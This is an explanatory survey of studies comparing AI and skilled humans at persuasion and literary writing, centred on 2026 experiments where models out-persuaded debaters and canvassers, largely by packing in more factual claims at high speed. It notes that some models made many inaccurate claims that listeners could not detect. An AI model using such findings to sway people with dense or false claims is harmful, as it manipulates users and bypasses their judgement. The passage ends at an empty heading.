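# Measuring AI persuasion and literary writing against skilled human writers

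## How writing and persuasion are compared

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Researchers have compared their output with the work of people with a recognised skill, such as competitive debaters, professional fundraisers and graduates of creative writing programmes. Studies of persuasion measure how a text affects its audience, while studies of literary quality record how readers judge the text itself.

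A text can do well on measures of persuasion and badly on measures of literary quality, or the reverse. For example, a fundraising letter full of figures may raise a lot of money even if no reader admires the prose, and every reader may admire a short story without changing their opinions. A result on one measure is therefore weak evidence about the other. Readers' ratings of how persuasive they found a text are also weak evidence that it persuaded them, because people can be wrong about what moved them. Experiments on persuasion often collect these ratings, but their main outcome is a change in attitude or behaviour.

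### Measuring a change of mind

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses a now fairly standard design. A participant reads a policy stance and rates it on three 0–100 items, which the researchers average. Software then randomly assigns the participant to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chatbot that discusses a neutral subject. After two to ten exchanges, the participant rates the stance again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between a persuader's group and the neutral group, which serves as the control. It is measured in percentage points (pp), each equal to one point on the 0–100 scale.

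In an invented example, 900 people rate a proposal to make a city's buses free. Then 300 talk to an AI that argues for the proposal, 300 to a human who does the same, and 300 to a chatbot about gardening. Each group's average rating is 50 before the conversations. Afterwards, the averages are 60, 57 and 52, respectively. Measured against the gardening group, the AI's effect is 60 − 52 = 8 percentage points and the human's is 57 − 52 = 5, so the AI leads by 3 percentage points.

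Reporting gains of 10 and 7 without the gardeners would probably overstate the effect of persuasion, because the gardeners gained 2 points although nobody tried to persuade them. People answer a question differently the second time, perhaps because they have thought it over or guessed what the researchers hope to see. Whatever caused the gardeners' gain presumably affected the other groups too. If the gardeners had risen to 57, the human persuaders would have had no effect, even though their audience moved 7 points.

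The AI's lead would still be 3 pp in that case, because the control figure cancels when one effect is subtracted from the other. The control group matters for claims that a persuader has any effect, and for claims about the relative size of two effects. For example, 8 is 60% more than 5, while 10 is only about 43% more than 7.

Random assignment keeps participants from choosing their own partner. If they chose, those who picked the AI might already be more open to changing their minds, and their openness would be mistaken for the AI's persuasiveness. Random assignment spreads such differences evenly, at least in large groups. The control group's activity also matters. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the control participants used the same chat interface as everyone else and talked about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners.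 Everyone therefore had the experience of chatting with a machine, and only the persuasion differed.

The published estimates are a little more refined than a subtraction of averages. Researchers fit a statistical model of roughly this form:

final rating = starting rating + issue + group + persuader + participant

The "group" term is the persuasive effect, estimated for people who began at the same level on the same issue. The last two terms account for one persuader holding many conversations and one participant possibly taking part in several. If ten debaters hold fifty conversations each, the 500 conversations still reflect the skill of only ten people. The estimate has a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment.

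Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. This blinding limits how much beliefs about AI affect the ratings, but participants can still guess, especially if their partner writes several paragraphs in a second.

Dropouts can also bias the comparison. If a persuader irritates hostile participants into leaving, those who remain will look well persuaded. One remedy is to run the analysis twice, first removing the highest scores from the group that kept more of its members, then removing the lowest scores instead. The two results show how far the dropouts could have shifted the outcome.

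An average effect also does not show how much individual people moved. An effect of 8 percentage points may mean that everyone moved 8 points, or that one person in ten moved 80 and the rest did not move, and the two would have very different consequences in an election. The scale also does not distinguish sound argument from manipulation, which is roughly influence that misleads people or bypasses their judgement.

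The persuader may write a single message instead of holding a conversation, as in Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness*, which set out an early method for comparing arguments by models with arguments by people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with fixed 200-word messages. Studies can also measure actions, which are worth measuring separately because people may agree with a cause without donating to it. In one of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, so one percentage point equals a penny per person.

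### Judging literary quality

In a blind pairwise comparison of literary writing, the same reader sees an AI text and a human text written to the same brief, without being told who wrote either, and picks the better one. The human text is the standard, so there is no control group, and the comparison does not measure any change in the reader. Persuasion experiments cannot easily test the AI and the human on the same person, because someone the AI has just persuaded no longer holds their original view when the human argues the same issue.

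Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked both writers and models to write an excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of a named author. They randomised the order of the texts and their placement on the screen, since readers may favour whichever text comes first. Readers judged writing quality from the two excerpts alone. In a separate question about stylistic fidelity, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it. The two answers can differ, since a close imitation can be dull.

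The alternative to pairwise choice is a rating scale, where readers score each text, say from 1 to 10, either overall or on separate qualities such as plot and language. Unlike a forced choice, scores can show that both texts are bad and how far apart they are. But readers use the scale differently, and two who think equally well of a text may give it a 7 and a 5. Pairwise choice avoids this problem because each reader only has to apply the same standard to both texts.

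The choice of readers matters as much as the way they answer. Expert readers have training in writing or literature. Chakrabarty and colleagues used people from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, which offer the country's highest degree for practising writers. These experts had also written the human excerpts, though none judged their own. The general readers were college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. We may learn something about editors and prize juries from the experts' choices, and about people who buy books from the general readers' choices. If the two groups disagree, neither is necessarily mistaken.

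The win rate, one of three statistics that summarise readers' choices, is the share of comparisons in which they choose the AI text. If they choose it in 60 of 100 comparisons, the win rate is 60%. A win rate of 50% means an even split.

The odds ratio (OR) needs more care. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a win rate of 60% gives the AI text odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The human text then has odds of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the first figure by the second, which gives 2.25. Because one text's win is the other's loss, the result is the square of the AI's odds, and it grows much faster than the win rate:

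| AI win rate | Odds of the AI text | Odds ratio, AI to human |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 3 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 |

An odds ratio of 9 therefore means that readers chose the AI text three times as often as the human text, not nine times. In a simple two-way comparison, the win rate is the square root of the odds ratio divided by one plus that square root. For an odds ratio of 9, the win rate is 3/(1 + 3), or 3/4.

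The third statistic, kappa, measures how far readers agree with one another beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose three readers judge each of 100 pairs of texts, and they are unanimous on 70 and split two to one on 30. All three pairings of readers agree when the verdict is unanimous, and one of the three agrees when it is split, so average agreement is 0.70 + 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.80. If the readers chose the AI text half the time overall, two readers choosing at random would agree half the time. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

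How to interpret a win rate depends on kappa. A win rate of 50% with a kappa near 1 means that readers agree on which texts are better and that half of those texts are the AI's. The same win rate with a kappa near 0 may mean that readers could not tell the texts apart, that their tastes differ, or that they clicked at random. This ambiguity is one reason to ask readers to justify each choice in writing, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did. Kappa can also be low when readers usually agree. If readers choose the AI text 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.82, so an observed agreement of 0.85 yields a kappa of only 0.17.

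### The human opponent

A lead of 3 percentage points or a win rate of 60% means little unless the reader knows who the AI was compared with. The expert baseline is the group of skilled humans whose work the researchers compare with the AI's. A description of the baseline has to include how the researchers selected, paid and prepared those people.

Crowd workers, who sign up online for small paid tasks, are the cheapest opponents but the weakest test, because they are ordinary people with little at stake. Selected amateurs are harder to beat. For their 2026 comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a four-round elimination tournament among 1,154 crowd workers and invited roughly the best tenth. Tournament results depend on luck as well as skill, since each contestant holds only a limited number of conversations, so a fair test requires a fresh set of conversations afterwards, which the researchers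 ran. They also recruited professional canvassers from a fundraising firm and champion debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

These groups have different skills and shouldn't be ranked on a single scale. Debaters train to persuade judges and canvassers to persuade strangers, and both work mostly by speaking, whereas the experiment had them type. Similarly, a novelist may write very well in her own voice but imitate Hemingway poorly. Firestone's distinction between performance and competence, which appears in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, applies here because the way researchers administer a task may hide what a person or machine can do.

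Pay and preparation also affect performance. The ordinary crowd workers in the 2026 persuasion experiments earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth, and had no notice of the issues. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and were told the issues a week ahead. The debaters earned £30 an hour plus a bonus that rose with their effectiveness relative to the AI. They chose the issues themselves and had three weeks' notice and about eight paid hours of research. None of them could paste in prepared text, so how fast they wrote affected the result. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their writers $75 an excerpt and set no time limit, so a writer could spend a week on 450 words.

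Published comparisons do not always report how many people took part or how expert they were. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022), which proposes common principles for comparing people with machine learning systems, lists this omission as a pitfall. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they had, none of which is specific to those fields.

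### Preparing the machine and fixing the rules

AI models can also be prepared, either by in-context prompting or by fine-tuning. In-context prompting means giving a model instructions and examples in its prompt, without further training. Chakrabarty and colleagues' prompt contained 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content, and the human writers received the same material. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen texts, such as one author's complete works, which changes the model itself. A result for a prompted model therefore does not carry over to a fine-tuned one, just as a result for an unprepared debater does not carry over to one with three weeks' notice.

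AI-text detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a text, and they can mistake human writing for machine writing or the reverse. Researchers use them to check that people wrote the supposedly human contributions, and to test whether readers give lower ratings to the texts that detectors rate as most likely machine-written.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis before collecting the data, so that readers can tell if researchers later pick the most flattering analysis instead. It matters a good deal in this field because a single experiment may give researchers several models, two groups of readers and two or three outcomes to choose from.

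Researchers can also preregister what would count as parity. Parity means performance shown to be within a stated margin of the expert baseline, on a stated task and for stated judges.

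## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments in which crowd workers, debaters and canvassers competed with AI models. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI and funded the project. The 6,923 participants held 18,978 conversations. The first three experiments measured opinions, and the fourth measured donations to charity.

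The opinions concerned ten British policy proposals, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and backing a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory. Persuaders argued for a proposal in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. Six models took part across the experiments: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. The researchers told each model to persuade by giving information, because this strategy had worked best in their 2025 study of political persuasion. That study included 76,977 UK adults and 19 models, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*. The 2026 results therefore describe AI told to use this strategy, and a chatbot may argue differently without that instruction.

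The paper first appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. In a later revision, the researchers added a follow-up survey, changed the donation figures and narrowed the title to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

### The human groups

The weakest opponents were 132 crowd workers, chosen to be representative of the UK population. The next group came from the selection tournament, an idea suggested by research showing that the best amateur forecasters keep outperforming their peers. Over three weeks, the contestants held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of 2,634 people, and those with the highest estimated persuasive ability advanced from each round. Contestants learned only whether they had advanced, so the winners knew they were good at the task but not why.

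The 56 elite debaters included four world champions and eleven continental champions, and they averaged nearly nine years in competition. They chose the proposals by vote, and the other human groups then had to argue the same ones. Each debater also held about five practice conversations with real participants but got no feedback on how persuasive they had been. The typical canvasser among the 19 had held about 10,000 conversations over their career.

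The £1,000 bonuses in the paper's abstract went only to the top-ranked persuader in a group, with smaller prizes for second to fourth place. Most of the performance pay came from a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 times the ratio of the persuader's effect to the AI's. The debaters averaged about £8.50 per conversation, which implies they were about 57% as persuasive as the AI. The canvassers had the highest hourly rate but no bonus per conversation, so a canvasser with no hope of a prize earned nothing extra by trying harder.

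| Group | People | Pay | Preparation | Effect over control, pp (95% interval) | AI's lead, pp (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12/hour; £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24/hour; about £8 per conversation; prizes | 4 days' notice; about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
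| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140/hour; prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30/hour; about £8.50 per conversation; prizes | 21 days' notice; about 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached debaters | 43 | £30/hour; about £10 per conversation; prizes | About 6 weeks' notice; about 16 paid hours in all | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

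The AI outperformed every human group. The human groups differed less than their backgrounds might suggest. Tournament winners moved people 2.5 points further than random laypeople did, but they also had better pay, more notice and more practice, so we can't attribute the gap to selection alone. Champion debaters, who had a day of research, moved people about one point further than the tournament winners, though the two groups' intervals overlap. The canvassers did about as well as the tournament winners.

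### Two figures for the same gap

The paper reports the AI's lead over the elite debaters as both 4.6 and 6.0 percentage points. The lower figure comes from a model that pools the first three experiments and compares each human group with the AI's average effect across them, about 12.9 points. The higher figure, with an interval of 4.6 to 7.4, comes from a model that estimates the AI's effect separately in each experiment. It is higher because the AI did better in the elite debaters' experiment than it did on average. In the table, the lead over the coached debaters is a per-experiment figure, and the others are pooled.

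The 6.0 figure is the more direct comparison because the debaters' experiment randomly assigned participants to a debater or an AI. The pooled figure of 4.6 draws on more conversations, but some of the AI conversations took place in later months, with other participants and partly other models. The AI leads by either figure, and dropouts do not explain the lead. Slightly fewer people left the AI and control groups in the first two experiments, but the AI stayed ahead when the researchers made the least favourable assumption about those who left.

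Some individuals could be more persuasive than the AI even if their group's average is lower, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates, with two each for the 43 debaters who took part twice. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI in those experiments. Individual estimates are uncertain because the groups averaged only about 8 to 25 conversations per person, so the statistical model pulls each estimate towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, but about 16 would have been significantly higher by chance if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI. A person who can reliably beat these models may exist, but identifying them would take many more conversations.

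The AI was also ahead on all ten proposals, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who began by disagreeing. It led by 8.7 points among those a quarter of the way up the range of starting attitudes, and by 3.7 points among those three quarters of the way up. This may be partly because people who start higher on the scale have less room to rise, since someone who starts at 85 can gain only 15 points. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4 among those who knew more.

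### Coaching the debaters

Board game players have improved by studying programs that beat them. To find out whether persuaders could do the same, the researchers brought back 43 of the debaters and gave them two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

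The debaters then argued the same proposals again, under the same incentives. They wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, so they had evidently noticed what the AI was doing. Their persuasive effect rose by an estimated 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), which is compatible with no improvement.

The AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. The estimated benefit of coaching accounts for only about half of that fall, and the rest presumably reflects other differences between the two experiments. Eight hours is also a short time to change habits formed over years of competition. The result is evidence that brief coaching won't close the gap, but it doesn't show what a debater would achieve after a year of practice with regular feedback.

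### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in less than a second. To find out how much this difference mattered, the researchers added a version of the AI that had to write at human length and speed. It waited about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for an average of 51 words.

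The waiting was easy to impose, but the models kept missing the word target, some writing too much and others too little. Each day, the researchers therefore calculated a new target that would bring the overall average back into line:

new target = (debaters' average − share of sample collected × model's average so far) / (1 − share of sample collected)

For example, suppose a model should average 51 words but has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words. Averaging 45 over the remaining 60% would bring its final average to 51.

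Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6, so a small advantage for either side remains possible. The unconstrained AI beat the constrained version by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5). Because the researchers randomly assigned participants to one version or the other, this is good evidence that throughput caused most or all of the lead over the coached debaters. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Slow replies alone could make the AI less persuasive by boring people.

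Jack Clark seems to think it is fair to count throughput as part of persuasive ability. In *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) calls the results definitive and the limits on the AI "artificial constraints". He is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose Claude Opus models were the strongest persuaders in the study. Throughput does matter to a campaign choosing between a chatbot and a team of typists, because the campaign would get the chatbot's speed along with its arguments. The slowed version is a better test of whether AI argues better word for word, and in that version the AI tied with well-prepared humans.

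The experiment's software also made the humans slower than they might be elsewhere. They couldn't paste text, a rule meant to keep out AI-generated writing, and they couldn't type while waiting for the other person's reply. A debater who had researched the pension age for hours still had to type out each sentence, whereas someone answering messages for a campaign can often paste from a script. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have held the humans back. The researchers slowed the AI to a human pace but didn't try speeding up the humans with a searchable collection of prepared paragraphs, which would show how much of the 4-point lead came from typing.

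Speech might also reduce the gap. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, while people commonly speak at around 150. A talking AI would have to slow to a similar pace to be understood, and its listeners couldn't skim. Rapport and tone of voice might help the humans too, though the researchers cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and attentive listening added nothing. Even so, the AI's lead in typed conversation is not evidence that it would beat canvassers in person.

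### Counting the claims

The researchers attribute the AI's success to its writing speed, which lets it fit in more facts. To test this, they used software to extract every fact-checkable claim from the persuaders' messages and check each one by searching the web. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. The coached debaters made 54% more claims than before, but this was only 1.6 extra claims per conversation, which implies that they went from about 3 to between 4 and 5.

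Participants' ratings of their partners fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered its ratings by about 11.8 points each for strength of argument and for how much people felt they had learned, but by only 6 or 7 points for enjoyment and for feeling understood. People also found the slowed AI more human. The AI seems to have lost more persuasiveness from giving less information than from any loss of warmth.

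The most striking evidence compares averages across 13 conditions, each a human group or a version of the AI. Conditions with a higher claim density had larger persuasive effects, and a straight line accounts for 89% of the variation between the conditions' average effects (R² = 0.89). The researchers put claims on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 3 claims to 6 counts as the same step as going from 20 to 40, so each extra claim adds less than the one before.

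An R² this high makes claim density a very good predictor of which condition will persuade best, but it does not establish that the claims cause the persuasion. The conditions with the most claims also had the longest messages and usually the fastest replies, and anything else that rises with claims, such as fluency or apparent expertise, would produce a similar line. There are also only thirteen points, and two of them represent largely the same debaters before and after coaching. Since each point is an average, the line is weak evidence about whether one persuader does better in the conversations where they cite more facts.

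Claim counts alone also don't easily explain the constrained AI's results. It made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. When the researchers excluded this condition and compared humans and AI at equal numbers of claims, they found no clear difference, with humans 0.9 points behind (interval −3.0 to 1.1). When they included it, humans were 1.4 points ahead (−0.1 to 3.0). This is weak evidence that a human's claim may be slightly more persuasive than an AI's, perhaps because people choose their few facts with care.

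A stronger test would hold length and speed constant and randomly vary only the number of claims. Outsiders can't recount the claims in most of the existing conversations because the researchers have published their data and code but only 24 example conversations. The institute doesn't allow transcripts to be shared, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

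Claim density includes both true and false claims. Accuracy varied widely, with some models more accurate on average than the human groups and others far less accurate. Listeners could barely tell inaccurate persuaders from accurate ones, with a correlation of 0.05 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Mistakes by the automated fact-checker would tend to push this correlation towards zero, so people may have been somewhat better judges than that, but probably not good ones.

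Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes a hopeful interpretation by Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield. Stafford thinks it is good news for human reasonableness that facts persuade, because what people can be persuaded of will then depend on what someone can reasonably claim about reality. But a persuader can also reach a high claim density by inventing statistics. Stafford's argument therefore requires somebody to notice when a claim is false, which the participants mostly didn't do.

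### Asking for money

The fourth experiment tested whether the AI's lead extended from opinions to behaviour. The researchers had reason to doubt this, because their earlier work on political action had found that fact-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to act. They chose Save the Children as the charity because the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen canvassers took part. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each participant decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

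In the revised paper, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. The first version had 17.2 and 6.4 pence, or "nearly 3x", and the revision gives no reason for the change. The ratio is unreliable because its denominator, the canvassers' effect, is small and uncertain. In the first version, the interval for that effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 pence, so the true ratio could plausibly have been below two or above ten. The difference between the two effects, now 14.7 pence, is a better comparison.

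Participants also rated their partner on seven techniques that might encourage giving, and rated the AI higher on all seven. The largest gap was for helping people form a concrete plan to give, although the AI's only instruction was to explain what donations achieve. The AI may have used the other techniques unprompted, or people who liked the conversation may have given high marks for everything. In the second case, we can't tell from the ratings which technique worked.

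Linch, a writer for the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) that the paper substantially overstates its result, because the canvassers were asking for fractions of a pound and real decisions about donations may work differently. The charity's donors gave an average of about £36.50 each of their own money through the canvassers' firm, while the experiment's participants gave part of a bonus they had only just received.

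The objection limits what the result can predict, but it doesn't explain why the AI did better than the canvassers at the same task with the same £1, unless the canvassers' skill lies mainly in getting larger gifts. They may be good at stopping strangers, answering worries about a monthly payment, or sensing when to ask for more, none of which would help them much in the experiment. A test with donations of £20 or more from people's own accounts would be much more informative.

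### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back and asked them again about the proposals they had discussed. The median gap since the conversation was 10 months for the first two experiments and 5 months for the canvassers' experiment. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The people from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on their donations.

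About 15% of the AI's effect and 5% of the humans' remained at the follow-up, so the AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who ignore it. Each conversation also had only one later measurement, so most of the change might have lasted until the summer or vanished within a week.

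How much the decay matters depends on the purpose of the persuasion. A campaign that reaches voters the day before an election needs its effect to last only a day. Anyone hoping to change a country's views on immigration would need to keep talking to people, which is far cheaper with a chatbot than with canvassers. Nobody knows whether a fifth conversation would add to the effect of the first four or only restore what had faded, and the researchers list this as a question for future work.

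### Getting someone to listen

Participants earned about £12 an hour for giving a persuader 14 minutes of attention, which persuaders rarely get from strangers. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, sees this as the main reason not to panic. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. On those figures AI is cheaper, but by less than one might expect when there are no canvassers to pay.

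Paying the audience may have favoured the AI indirectly, even though the human persuaders had the same paid audience. Paid readers will probably work through several messages of 294 words each, while unpaid readers may give up after the first. If the AI's advantage comes from volume, it depends on people being willing to read that much, and the humans' short messages might lose less of their effect outside the experiment.

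The persuaders and participants were also strangers. Much persuasion by text takes place between friends, or between doctors and their patients, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that an existing relationship can make a message unusually effective. The AI's lead over unknown debaters is therefore little evidence of how it would compare with a friend or relative. The researchers add that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the groups they tested.

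Linch goes further and places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion in general. Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have changed the world than to the experiments. Linch also defines persuasion much more broadly, including building relationships, capturing attention and even founding ideologies, so the estimate could be right without contradicting the 2026 results. The lack of visible effects is hard to interpret as evidence about conversation alone, because we would expect few effects if AI were weak at persuasion, or if it were strong but hardly anyone had used it for that yet.

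## Written messages and formal debates

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write at human length and speed. Tests of written messages remove most of the advantage of writing more and faster, because both sides write to the same length and nobody is waiting for a reply. Formal debates limit this advantage too, since each side gets a fixed number of turns. In both settings, AI models have mostly done about as well as skilled people, without the clear lead they had in chat.

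### Political consultants

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested messages by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, against messages by eight American political consultants. Earlier studies had mostly used crowd workers, whose writing can be poor. The consultants all had experience in political messaging, so the task was close to their job. A tie with them is much better evidence than a tie with crowd workers that a campaign could replace its writers with a model.

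The consultants and GPT-4 received almost the same request, to write a short message persuading a reader to agree with a given statement. The statements covered six positions, for and against each of three topics: vaccine mandates, the claim that US elections are rigged, and the deportation of illegal immigrants. The consultants wrote three messages for each position. Their messages averaged 187 words, so the researchers asked GPT-4 to aim for that length.

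In late 2023, 4,955 Americans, split about evenly between Democrats and Republicans, took part. Each read one message per issue and then rated their support for the statement, while a control group gave ratings without reading a message. Some readers saw messages that GPT-4 had written in the language of a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers expected people to be easier to persuade in the language of their own party, but matching the language to the reader's party made no clear difference overall. Readers recognised the intended party only 46% of the time.

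| Position argued | Usual side | GPT-4's lead over consultants, pp | Lead when GPT-4 used the language of the reader's party, pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | Right | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Deportations are a good solution | Right | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Vaccine mandates are a bad response | Right | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Elections are not rigged | Left | 0.9 | −1.6 |
| Deportations are a bad solution | Left | −0.1 | −1.1 |
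| Vaccine mandates are a good response | Left | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Without the party language, GPT-4 led by an average of 4.6 percentage points on the right-wing positions and 0.8 on the left-wing ones. None of the differences on the left-wing positions was statistically significant. All eight consultants were Democrats, because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives. The consultants' right-wing messages were about as long as their left-wing ones, which suggests they may have tried equally hard on both. But a person can write a 187-word message for a cause they dislike without knowing which arguments its supporters find convincing. The left-wing positions are therefore the fairer test, and on those GPT-4, a 2023 model, roughly matched professionals arguing for their own side.

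The experiment had thousands of readers but only 18 human messages, so we know fairly precisely how well those 18 worked but much less about how messages from eight other consultants would have done. Consultants also often work in teams and may spend weeks on a message, and they may be more used to writing slogans and speeches than paragraphs of 8 to 12 sentences. On the other hand, a campaign using GPT-4 could generate hundreds of messages and test them, which the researchers didn't do.

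Prejudice against AI writing probably doesn't explain the result. When readers were asked to guess the author from eight options, "an AI language model" was the most common guess for both human and AI messages. Among those who had read only human messages, 25% chose it.

### Oxford-style debates

In an Oxford-style debate, two sides take turns arguing for and against a motion, and the audience decides who won. For *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) held 100 such debates between Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024, and 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. They chose a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 aspects of quality.

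The model won 51.2% of the time, which presumably means 256 of the 500 verdicts, with five raters per debate. If the verdicts were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way. People who read the same debate probably tend to agree, which would make the true margin wider, up to about 10 points if they always agreed. The model may therefore have been somewhat better or worse than its average opponent.

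The model ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by mean score, which sounds better than winning half the time. The scores for separate aspects may explain the difference. The model generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most matters of substance, such as evidence, originality and how convincing it was. If the overall score averages all the aspects, a debater can rise in the ranking by sounding more formal without winning more debates. The ranking is also uncertain because the human debaters averaged only five debates each, so some of the five people above the model may have had easy motions or generous raters.

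This near-tie contrasts with the chat contests, in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. Those contests used newer models, let the AI write far more than its opponents, and measured attitudes instead of verdicts. Any of these differences could explain the larger gap.

### DeepDebater and its coaches

In American policy debate, school and college teams support their claims with "cards", which are long quotations from published sources, each with a one-line summary above it. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, a system built for this format. DeepDebater divides a case into small tasks and gives each one to a team of AI agents running on GPT-4.1-mini. The agents search a database of more than 3 million cards, draft an argument and criticise the draft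 until a reviewing agent accepts it or they reach a set number of attempts.

Five coaches, each with over ten years' experience and several championship teams, rated six "advantages" (arguments that a proposed plan would have a particular benefit) rather than whole debates. DeepDebater had produced three and people had written the other three, and the coaches didn't know which were which. On a scale of 1 to 5, DeepDebater averaged 4.32 for quality, against 3.65 for the human work. It also scored higher on factual accuracy (4.45 to 3.98) and on how faithfully the summaries matched the quotations (4.81 to 4.05).

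Three arguments per side is a very small sample. The researchers picked the human arguments at random from a collection of high school and college material, so the expert baseline may have included work by fairly ordinary students. DeepDebater also drew its evidence from that collection, where human debaters had already found and trimmed the quotations. The coaches' ratings therefore suggest that the system is good at assembling other people's research into an argument, a useful skill but a narrower one than debating.

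Roush and colleagues ran 20 simulated whole debates in which DeepDebater faced cases that people had written in advance. DeepDebater won 85% of them with Gemini, Google's AI model, as the judge. It won 80% when Claude judged and 83% when GPT-4.1 did, although 83% isn't a possible share of 20 single verdicts.

Agreement among these models is weak evidence that human judges would agree with them. When Anthropic used models to score persuasiveness in 2024, the scores did not correlate well with how far people changed their views, perhaps because models give higher scores to their own arguments. The DeepDebater paper has the word "superpersuasive" in its title, but none of its experiments measured whether anyone changed their mind.

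### Earlier comparisons

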